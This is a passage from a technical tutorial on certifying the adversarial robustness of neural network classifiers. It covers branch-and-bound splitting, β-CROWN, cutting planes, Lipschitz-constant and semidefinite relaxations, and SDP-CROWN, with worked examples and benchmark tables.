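| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 | 1.5 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 1.0 | proven |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 1.0 | proven |

With h1 on, the bound stays at 1.5 because of the point (0.5, 0.5), where h2 is 0 but its upper line is still at 0.5. The second split removes that error. The same tree works for every ε below 0.6, so splitting raises the certified radius from 0.4 to the robust radius.

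### Splitting the input or splitting neurons

A verifier can also cut the input box in half along one coordinate and bound each half separately. In the running example, cutting at x1 = 0 gives a bound of 0.67 on the left half, which proves it, but 1.33 on the right half, which remains unproven. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0 gives 1.25 on both pieces, and one more cut through each completes the proof. The full proof takes nine subproblems instead of five.

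The simplest rule cuts the longest edge. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel and colleagues proposed a rule that tries a cut along every coordinate, computes a quick bound for both halves of each cut, and keeps the cut whose worse half has the best bound. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that the second rule is often preferable in practice but doesn't always help.

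Splitting the input box tightens the pre-activation bounds in every layer and works for any activation function. It never creates an empty subproblem, whereas neuron splits can, when they contradict each other. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so halving the range of one barely changes the bound, and trying them all before each split is slow. Splitting a neuron removes one source of relaxation error, and a ReLU network has a finite number of these sources.

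Input splitting works better when a network has few inputs, and neuron splitting when it has many. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that two of the 2021 competition's benchmarks, ACAS Xu and nn4sys, needed input splitting. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and nn4sys is a set of networks used in computer systems.

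### How β-CROWN uses a split

Once the search assumes that a neuron is off, it can replace the neuron's output with zero. The assumption also rules out every input where the pre-activation z is positive, but CROWN still minimises its final linear function over the whole ball, including the inputs that belong to the other subproblem.

Wang and colleagues solved this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. If the subproblem requires z ≤ 0, then β·z is never positive, so adding it to a lower bound on the margin gives another valid lower bound. If the subproblem requires z ≥ 0, the term to add is −β·z. In the backward pass, this only changes the combined weight of the split neuron's pre-activation by β or −β. The pass then continues as before, so the coefficients and constant of the final linear function depend on all the multipliers. CROWN's formulas give the minimum of this function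 on an L-infinity or L2 ball.

With β = 0 the result is CROWN's bound. The program raises it by gradient ascent on β and on the slopes α together.

For example, suppose the backward pass in the subproblem x1 + x2 ≤ 0 ends with the lower bound 0.8 − x1 − x2, again at ε = 0.5. The minimum of this bound over the whole box is −0.2. Adding β·(x1 + x2) gives 0.8 − (1 − β)·(x1 + x2), whose minimum over the box is 0.3 at β = 0.5 and 0.8 at β = 1, the exact minimum for this subproblem. At β = 2 it is back to −0.2. In the running example, β = 0 is the best choice everywhere, because the point where each bound is lowest satisfies the splits.

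The multipliers also reveal contradictory splits. Suppose one split requires z ≥ 0 and another neuron's split requires z + 0.1 ≤ 0. With equal multipliers, the added terms sum to −β·z + β·(z + 0.1) = 0.1·β. The bound grows without limit as β grows, which shows that the subproblem contains no inputs. CROWN without β cannot detect this, so a search based on it alone is not complete. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is sound and complete. They also showed that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best α and β give the same value as a linear program with the split constraints.

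Even when the search stops early, branch and bound can prove more images robust than a tighter relaxation without splitting. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN alone proved 15.8% of 1,000 test images robust. PRIMA, which bounds neurons jointly, proved 59.8% in an average of 42 seconds per image, while β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 72.7% in an average of 7 seconds. PGD attacks showed that no method could prove more than 73.2%.

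### Choosing the neuron to split

Choosing a poor neuron to split near the top of the tree means repeating the same work in every branch below it. BaBSR, Bunel and colleagues' rule for choosing neurons, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. When an unstable neuron has a negative weight w in the margin, the bound uses the neuron's upper line, whose constant term lowers the bound by |w|·(−u·l)/(u − l). Splitting the neuron removes this loss. BaBSR bases its score largely on such constants and ignores how the split changes the coefficients in earlier layers. In the running example, the loss is 0.5 for both neurons, so their scores are tied.

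Filtered smart branching (FSB) comes from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). It takes the few neurons with the best BaBSR scores, computes the actual bounds after splitting each one, and chooses the neuron whose split improves the bounds most.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on oval20, which has three CIFAR-10 networks (Base, Wide and Deep) with 100 properties each. Every property has its own L-infinity radius and one rival class. Each property had a one-hour limit, and the average times count a timeout as a full hour.

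| Method | Mean time, Base (s) | Mean subproblems, Base | Timeouts: Base, Wide, Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36%, 49%, 39% |
| CROWN bounds without β (Xu and colleagues) | 695 | 119,523 | 17%, 9%, 1% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6%, 3%, 0% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3%, 2%, 0% |

β-CROWN with FSB got through about 1,760 subproblems per second on the Base network, while the search with linear programs managed fewer than one every two seconds. Part of that difference is hardware, since the linear programs ran on ordinary processors. FSB halved the time by reducing the number of subproblems, even though each choice took longer.

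Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, asked whether it pays to look further ahead. FSB tries one split per candidate. Their method tries two levels, and does so only for the first five rounds of splitting, where a good choice matters most:

1. Pick 10 to 15 candidate neurons with a cheap score.
2. For each candidate, simulate the split, then split each side again on the neuron that the usual rule prefers.
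3. Score the results, favouring candidates that make progress on both sides. In Marabou, a split that fixes the state of *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other scores a·b/(a + b + 1), so 5 and 5 beats 9 and 1.
4. Split on the best candidate.

The simulation can also simplify the rest of the search. If a neuron is on in both halves of a simulated split, it is on everywhere, so Marabou can treat it as stable from then on.

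The table gives the number of queries solved in tests of lookahead in Marabou, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. The tests used both BaBSR and pseudo-impact, Marabou's own branching rule.

| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
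| MNIST, 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved instances comes from the first row, where the number of solved NAP queries rose from 30 to 47. These queries concern broad input regions defined by patterns of neuron activity, not small balls around images. Changing the depth parameter from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number solved from 47 to 36, still more than 30. Over all 2,355 queries, the gain was 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact.

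In α,β-CROWN, where FSB was already the default, lookahead mainly saved time. On six image classifiers, with time limits of 200 to 450 seconds, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 queries and FSB solved 617. α,β-CROWN tries an attack and a single bound for the whole ball before it splits. On the properties it could prove only by splitting, lookahead was 15% to 24% faster than FSB on average.

### Cutting planes

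Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that holds for every actual input to the network but excludes some of the impossible points that the relaxation allows. For example, the joint bound h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε from the section on linear bounds limits h1 + h2 to 1.0 at ε = 0.5, so the running example needs no split.

Commercial mixed-integer solvers are good at finding cuts, including ones that connect neurons in distant layers. Many of these cuts contain the binary variables that indicate whether a neuron is on or off, and β-CROWN's bounds leave those variables out. GCP-CROWN, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, extends the backward pass to any linear constraint on any layer, with one non-negative multiplier per constraint. The solver CPLEX looks for cuts on the CPU with its own branching switched off, while the GPU runs the search and adds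 each cut as it arrives. The search takes the easiest subproblems first, so that more cuts are available when it reaches the hard ones.

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to settle all 300 oval20 properties. On the Base network, the average time fell from 118 to 4 seconds and the average number of subproblems from 208,018 to 2,581. Oval21 is a harder set, in which attacks found no counterexamples to 27 of the 30 properties. GCP-CROWN proved 22 or 23 (the paper's text and table give different numbers), compared with 11 for the best tools in the 2021 competition.

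CPLEX often finds no cuts in time on large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, which instead takes cuts from the search itself, much like clause learning in an SMT solver. Let a_1 and a_3 be 1 when neurons 1 and 3 are on and 0 when they are off. If the search has proven that no counterexample has both neurons off, any counterexample must satisfy a_1 + a_3 ≥ 1. Because this constraint is linear, it can tighten a bound even before the search has split either neuron.

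Such a cut rarely helps if used directly. If the tree split on neuron 1 first, the other half of the tree already has a_1 = 1 and so satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore removes splits that contributed little to the proof and computes the bound again. If "neuron 3 is off" is enough for the proof on its own, the cut becomes a_3 = 1, which applies to the other half too. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees at the start and shares cuts between them. In the running example, splitting on h1 first in one tree proves that h1 must be on in any counterexample, and splitting on h2 first in another proves the same for h2. Only the case with both on remains, and its bound is 1.0.

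Zhou, Brix and colleagues tested BICCOS on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. It proved 125 of 200 properties on CIFAR-100 and 140 of 200 on TinyImageNet, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN. The solver's cuts had not helped on these networks.

### Clipping away the proven part

β-CROWN could recompute the pre-activation bounds of every hidden neuron in each subproblem, but this takes too long on large networks. In practice, verifiers compute them once for the whole ball and reuse them throughout the tree, even though tighter bounds would hold deeper down. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, update them cheaply, using linear functions that the search has already computed.

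An inconclusive bound still rules out counterexamples in part of the input region. In the running example, the subproblem x1 + x2 ≥ 0 has the upper bound 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 on h1 + h2. This bound must be at least 1.2 at any counterexample. Since x2 is at most 0.5, that requires x1 ≥ 0.3, and since x1 is at most 0.5, it requires x2 ≥ −0.1. On the smaller box, x1 − x2 ranges over [−0.2, 0.6] instead of [−1, 1], and the bound on h1 + h2 falls from 1.5 to 1.15. This is below 1.2, so the proof is complete without the second split. CORA uses the same reasoning to shrink its input sets.

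This version, relaxed clipping, keeps the region a box, so one update tightens the limits of all neurons. Complete clipping keeps the exact cut and tightens selected neurons one at a time. With a single constraint, the best limit depends on one multiplier, which the program finds by sorting a list of candidate values. If there are several constraints, the program applies them one after another. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for the solver Gurobi. Neuron splits also supply constraints, because a linear bound on the split neuron turns "this neuron is on" into a condition on the inputs.

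On three benchmarks that use input splitting, complete clipping greatly reduced the number of subproblems, but this didn't always save time:

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With complete clipping | Time without (s) | Time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control systems) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 2,846 |

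The number of proven properties stayed the same, except on ACAS Xu, where it rose by one. Clipping made a bigger difference on a hard stability problem for a quadrotor controller, where α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days without clipping but finished in 22 hours with complete clipping.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues also ran the successive methods on the same hardware. The table shows the share of properties each method proved. The time limit was 200 seconds for CNN-B-Adv and 100 seconds for the last two rows.

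| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS and clipping | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv, ε = 0.3 | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix, ε = 2/255 | 42.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, ε = 2/255 | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | – | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | – | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

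Differences of one or two percentage points in this table may not mean much. The original BICCOS paper reported 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, also with a limit of 200 seconds, but the rerun reached only 51.0%.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, but a sigmoid or sine curve has no such point, so every split leaves some relaxation error. The verifier must therefore choose where to split as well as which neuron to split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. GenBaB computes these points in advance for a grid of possible intervals [l, u] and looks them up during the search. Preparing this lookup table took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model.

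GenBaB also has its own score for choosing which neurons to branch on. BaBSR drops the linear terms, whereas GenBaB propagates those terms directly to the input using stored linear bounds on each neuron.

Shi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD attacks and tested them at ε = 1/255, with a limit of 300 seconds. They left out images that CROWN could prove and images with a known counterexample, and kept up to 100 of the rest. On a sine network with layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 images without splitting and 60 with GenBaB. The count rose from 28 to 58 on a sigmoid network of the same size, and from 44 to 82 on one with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Most of the improvement on the sine network came from the new score. A version of BaBSR with splits at the midpoint proved 9 images, the new score raised this to 56, and optimising the split points raised it to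 60.

On a small vision transformer, the number proved rose from 3 to 72 out of a possible 92. But this model also contains ReLUs, and splitting only the ReLUs was enough to prove 70.

### Exponential growth and timeouts

Each level of splitting can double the number of open subproblems. If every branch needs 30 splits before its bound becomes positive, bounding the leaves alone would take a week at the 1,760 subproblems per second β-CROWN processed on oval20. Doubling the hardware speed allows only one more level in the same time. Branching rules, cuts and clipping can help much more by reducing the depth, since a tree ten levels shallower is about a thousand times smaller, but the worst case remains exponential.

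When a search times out, it has only a negative lower bound on the margin, which is not evidence that the network is fragile. The search with linear programs timed out on 36 of the 100 properties for the oval20 Base network, and GCP-CROWN later settled all of them. A certified radius found by bisection with a time limit also depends on the computer and the limit.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, BICCOS with clipping left 37 of the 200 properties undecided. Some may be true, and others may have counterexamples that the attacks missed.

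## Proving L2 balls for a given network

CROWN and its successors accept L2 balls but often prove very little about them. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,546 neurons, α-CROWN proved 2.5% of 200 test images robust at ρ = 8/255. BICCOS, which adds splitting and cuts, proved 6%. A much older and simpler method, which multiplies one number per layer, proved 47.5%. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported these figures in *SDP-CROWN*, explained why bound propagation does so badly here, and proposed a remedy.

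### Why separate intervals lose precision

CROWN handles the L2 ball exactly in the first layer's pre-activation bounds and in the final dual-norm formula. The error comes from the ReLUs in between. CROWN bounds each ReLU with lines based on that neuron's own pre-activation interval [l, u], so the lines have to hold on the whole box that these intervals form, including combinations of values that no input in the ball produces.

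Suppose the n pre-activations of a layer range over an L2 ball of radius r around zero. Each of them can reach r, but only when all the others are zero. The smallest box around this ball also contains the corner where all n equal r. That corner is √n·r from the centre, or 100r for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

This loosens the bound. Suppose the margin subtracts the outputs of 100 such neurons. Their sum is at most 10r, reached when every pre-activation is r/10. CROWN bounds each output from above by the line z/2 + r/2, so the constants alone add up to 50r and the complete bound is 55r.

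The running example has only two hidden neurons, so it loses less. Each pre-activation is at most √2·ρ, so interval analysis bounds h1 + h2 by 2√2·ρ and certifies a radius of 0.424. Linear bounds improve this to (1 + √2)·ρ and 0.497, as the section on linear bounds showed. Both methods ignore the fact that

z1² + z2² = (x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2ρ²,

so the pair (z1, z2) never leaves a disc of radius √2·ρ.

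Branch and bound can remove this error by splitting neurons. That works when the ball is small and few neurons are unstable, but on larger balls the search runs out of time.

### Multiplying layer norms

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If the margin is m at the centre and has Lipschitz constant L, it stays positive at every distance below m/L. Once L is known, certifying another input only requires running the network on it and dividing the margin by L.

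The simplest way to find a valid L is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. An affine layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The ReLU's constant is 1 because it never moves two values further apart.

In the running example, the first layer's matrix has norm √2 and the margin's output weights, (−1, −1), have length √2. Their product is 2, so the certified radius is 1.2/2 = 0.6. The exact radius is also 0.6, because h1 + h2 is at most 2ρ on the disc and the two classes tie at (0.6, 0).

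The constant used here is that of the margin itself, and using the constant of the whole list of scores instead can give a smaller radius. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) certifies a radius of m/(√2·L), where L is the constant of the whole list. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. In the running example, class A's score never changes, but the formula still divides by √2 and certifies a radius of only 0.424.

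The product of the layers' norms is exact in the running example because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In most networks it is much too large. Suppose one layer multiplies only the first of two coordinates by 10, and the next multiplies only the second by 10. Together they stretch every vector by exactly 10, but the product of their norms is 100. Such overestimates multiply as networks get deeper.

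A global constant also does not depend on where the input lies. At (−1, 0) the running example again has a margin of 1.2, so the Lipschitz product certifies a radius of 0.6. But both neurons are off at this point and stay off up to a distance of 0.71. Even interval analysis certifies a radius of 1.13 here, and the nearest counterexamples are about 1.56 away.

### LipSDP and local Lipschitz constants

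Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so most methods look for a better upper bound than the product. LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, starts from the fact that the ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. Take any two inputs and write Δx for the difference between them, Δz and Δh for the resulting differences in a neuron's pre-activation and output, and Δy for the difference in the network's output. Then

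Δh·(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0 for every neuron.

LipSDP gives each of these inequalities a non-negative multiplier and adds them up. The constant L is valid if L²·|Δx|² − |Δy|² is at least this weighted sum for every Δx and Δh. Both sides are quadratic, so this condition requires a certain symmetric matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning its quadratic form is never negative. Finding the smallest such L is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard solvers can handle if it isn't too large. In the running example, a multiplier of 4 for both neurons proves L = 2. No smaller L is valid, because with both neurons on, the margin falls by 2 for every unit increase in x1.

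Fazlyab and colleagues offered three versions: one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, and one that also couples pairs of neurons. The coupled version, which they presented as the most accurate, is unsound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample, a network with two hidden neurons and a true constant of about 1, for which the coupled version accepts any L, however small. The coupling wrongly assumes that differences between neurons obey the slope limits too. Suppose one ReLU's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first pre-activation rises by 0.5 more than the second, but its output rises by 1 less, a slope of −2. The other two versions are valid.

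Running time limits LipSDP to fairly small networks. With one multiplier per neuron, it took 5 seconds on a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds on one of 3,000. Splitting a deep network into short pieces and multiplying their Lipschitz constants makes larger depths feasible but loses some accuracy.

Later methods need less computation for deep networks. ECLipsE replaces the large SDP with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows linearly with depth. A faster variant uses closed formulas, but its bounds are typically looser, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the approach to local constants, which only have to hold on a given ball. It bounds each neuron's slope over the ball, so a neuron that is off throughout the ball has a slope of 0 instead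 of the range from 0 to 1. At (−1, 0) in the running example, this gives a local constant of zero on any ball with a radius below 0.71. On very small balls, the paper's bounds approached the norm of the network's derivative at the centre, and no valid bound can be smaller than that norm.

Some published Lipschitz estimates are not upper bounds. CLEVER, for example, extrapolates from sampled values, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that CLEVER gives no formal certificate.

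### Semidefinite relaxations of the margin

Semidefinite programming can also bound the margin on one particular ball directly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, begin by writing h = ReLU(z) without any case distinction:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0.

The last condition forces h to equal either 0 or z, and the other two make it the larger of these. The last condition also contains products of variables, so the problem isn't linear. Raghunathan and colleagues introduce a new variable for every product and arrange these variables in a matrix that has one row and one column for each input, each neuron and the number 1. An actual input to the network produces a matrix of rank one. Dropping the rank-one condition and requiring only that the matrix be positive semidefinite makes the problem convex.

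A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. The relaxation therefore turns every variable into a vector and every product into a dot product. The number 1 becomes a unit vector e, and a variable's value is the component of its vector along e. The condition h·(h − z) = 0 now puts the tip of h on a sphere that has z as its diameter, which implies

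value of h ≤ ½·(value of z) + ½·(length of z).

In the running example, the squared lengths of the vectors x1 and x2 add up to at most ρ² in the L2 ball. By the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then add up to at most 2ρ², so the lengths of these two vectors add up to at most 2ρ. Adding the inequality above for both neurons gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ρ ≤ 2ρ, and the certified radius is 0.6.

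On an L-infinity ball the relaxation is weaker, because it limits x1 and x2 separately. The two lengths can then add up to 2√2·ε, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ (1 + √2)·ε and a certified radius of 0.497, still larger than the 0.4 from separate triangles. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same pair of neurons to illustrate the difference, and prove that for networks with random weights, the linear relaxation is looser than the semidefinite one by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension.

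These relaxations take a lot of computation because of the matrix. For 10,000 inputs and neurons in total, it has about 100 million entries. Solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so a network with twice as many takes about eight times as long. Chiu, Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and hardware acceleration.

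*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) introduces product variables only for selected pairs of neurons and imposes the semidefinite condition on two-by-two blocks. The resulting relaxation lies between the linear and semidefinite relaxations in both precision and running time, but the paper tests it only on L-infinity balls.

### Exact search over linear regions

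Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, compute the robust radius exactly by exploring the input space outwards from the centre. Their algorithm, GeoCert, moves through the network's linear regions, which are polytopes that meet their neighbours along complete faces:

1. Find the polytope that contains the centre, and compute the distance from the centre to each of its faces.
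2. Put the faces in a queue, nearest first.
3. Take the nearest face from the queue. If it lies on the decision boundary, where two classes tie, its distance is the robust radius.
4. Otherwise, cross the face into the next polytope, add that polytope's faces to the queue, and go back to step 3.

In the running example, all four regions meet at the centre, so the search enters them immediately. The decision boundary consists of the segment from (0.6, −0.6) to (0.6, 0.6) and two diagonal lines that start at its ends. The segment is 0.6 from the centre and the diagonals are 0.85 away, so GeoCert returns 0.6.

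Finding the distance to a face means solving a linear program for the L-infinity norm or a quadratic program for L2. Unlike a mixed-integer solver, GeoCert has a valid certificate whenever it is stopped, because it has already searched everything closer than the nearest face in the queue. A Lipschitz constant L speeds up the search. If the margin at a face is m, the decision boundary must be at least m/L further on, so GeoCert can postpone faces where the margin is large.

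Jordan and colleagues tested two tiny networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 70 and 40 hidden neurons. Over 128 images, the average L2 robust radii were 1.555 and 1.607. Fast-Lip, a method by Weng and colleagues that bounds local Lipschitz constants, certified radii of 1.289 and 1.319 in about a hundredth of a second. GeoCert took 4.8 and 21.9 seconds on average, and a mixed-integer solver took 4.0 and 5.8 seconds.

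On a network with three layers of 20 neurons, neither exact method finished within five minutes. By then, GeoCert had certified larger radii than the mixed-integer solver, for example 2.251 against 2.0 on one image. But the solver was tested only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so most of that difference may come from the coarse grid. GeoCert can't be used on networks of realistic size because the ball contains too many regions.

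GeoCert's exact answers can also be used to check attacks. Its counterexamples were on average 31.6% closer to the input than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method for finding small L2 changes.

### SDP-CROWN's one extra number per layer

SDP-CROWN applies the semidefinite relaxation to one layer at a time and uses the result inside CROWN's backward pass. Suppose the pre-activations z of a layer lie in an L2 ball with centre m and radius r, and the backward pass has reached an expression c·ReLU(z), where c lists the combined weights of the layer's neurons. The theorem by Chiu, Chen and colleagues states that for any list of slopes g and any λ > 0,

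c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½·(λ·(r² − |m|²) + |φ|²/λ)

for every z in the ball, where φ has the entries

φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λ·m_i, g_i + λ·m_i, 0).

The proof relaxes the problem of minimizing c·ReLU(z) − g·z over the ball to an SDP. Only the ball constraint connects the neurons, so the large matrix splits into a small one for each neuron. The neurons share only one unknown, the ball constraint's multiplier λ, and the others have closed formulas. For a layer of n neurons, a general semidefinite relaxation needs about n² variables, while SDP-CROWN adds one. SDP-CROWN tunes λ and α-CROWN's slopes together by gradient ascent.

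SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that α-CROWN has chosen and replaces only the constant term. For a ball centred at zero, α-CROWN's constant is r times the sum of the absolute values of the negative slopes, while SDP-CROWN's, with the best λ, is r times the Euclidean norm of those slopes. For n slopes, the sum can be up to √n times the norm, so the improvement can reach the full factor of √n. In the example with 100 neurons, the constant drops from 50r to 5r and the bound from 55r to 10r, which is exact.

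In the running example, the pre-activations fill a disc of radius √2·ρ and both slopes are −½. Their absolute values add up to 1, but their length is only 1/√2. The constant therefore falls from √2·ρ to ρ, and h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ρ ≤ 2ρ:

| Method | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.83ρ | 0.424 |
| Linear bounds | 2.41ρ | 0.497 |
| Lipschitz product | 2ρ | 0.6 |
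| Semidefinite relaxation | 2ρ | 0.6 |
| SDP-CROWN | 2ρ | 0.6 |
| Exact search | 2ρ | 0.6 |

SDP-CROWN also needs a ball for every deeper layer. The basic version computes each ball's radius by multiplying ρ by the spectral norms of all layers up to that point, so it shares part of the weakness of the Lipschitz product. If the norms are large, the balls soon become too big to be useful.

### Results on nine retrained networks

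Chiu, Chen and colleagues tested the first 200 test images on each of nine networks, three for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. The table gives verified accuracy. "Splitting" is the best result among β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. These methods had up to 300 seconds per image, and their results never differed by more than five percentage points. "Ceiling" is the upper bound on verified accuracy given by the counterexamples that PGD attacks found. A dash means the method was too slow to run.

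| Network and ρ | Accuracy | α-CROWN | Splitting | Lipschitz product | LipSDP | SDP-CROWN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 79% | 1.5% | 41% | 29% | 30.5% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 87.5% | 0% | 19.5% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% | – | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 62% | 7.5% | 20% | 39% | 39% | 49% | 55.5% |
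| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 66% | 0% | 3% | 33% | – | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 51% | 24.5% | 36% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 42.5% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 24/255 | 60.5% | 6% | 18% | 33% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, 24/255 | 53% | 22.5% | 31.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 46% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 74% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | – | 63.5% | 72.5% |

SDP-CROWN beat the Lipschitz product on every network, by 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points, and took 2.5 to 88 seconds per image. LipSDP improved on the product by at most two points, although computing its constant took up to 1.9 hours per network. Salman and colleagues' LP-All approach, which solves linear programs to bound every neuron, was feasible on three networks and never did better than LipSDP.

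The MLP, which has only 200 hidden neurons, is the only network where splitting beat SDP-CROWN and the only one on which a full semidefinite solver could finish. The solver took about 0.3 hours per image and reached 53%, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, so treating the layers one at a time loses a lot of precision.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues retrained all nine networks to have small Lipschitz constants. They first trained each network normally, then trained a new copy to match its outputs while keeping its spectral norms small. This directly favours the Lipschitz product, and it also favours SDP-CROWN by keeping the balls for the deeper layers small. It also lowers accuracy. The MLP labels only 79% of handwritten digits correctly, whereas the fully connected MNIST networks on which Fazlyab and colleagues compared Lipschitz bounds all exceeded 97%. The table therefore shows what these methods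 can prove about networks prepared for them, but not how they would perform on a network trained for accuracy alone.

### Networks with large Lipschitz constants

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, adding five networks whose training had not limited the Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz product proved nothing on any of them, and SDP-CROWN's results fell well short of the ceiling.

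The main reason is the shape of the sets. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. SDP-CROWN can use ellipsoids instead of balls, but only axis-aligned ones. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 10 and shrinks another to a tenth, producing a thin ellipse tilted by 45 degrees. The smallest axis-aligned ellipse around it is a circle, which is 100 times as wide as the thin ellipse in its narrow direction.

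Their new version, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted ellipsoid. It also optimises the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN, which matters when the ball isn't centred at zero. Keeping the exact shape would normally bring back a large semidefinite condition, which requires σ·I − M to be positive semidefinite, where the matrix M contains the weights. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a simpler sufficient condition. In its basic form, σ must be at least the sum of the absolute values in each row of M. Adjustable scaling factors for the rows and columns make this condition less conservative. In convolutional layers most entries of M are zero, so a graphics card can compute the sums quickly.

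The table shows verified accuracy on the five networks, again for 200 images. The methods with splitting had 150 seconds per image.

| Network and ρ | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | With splitting | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 3% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
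| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

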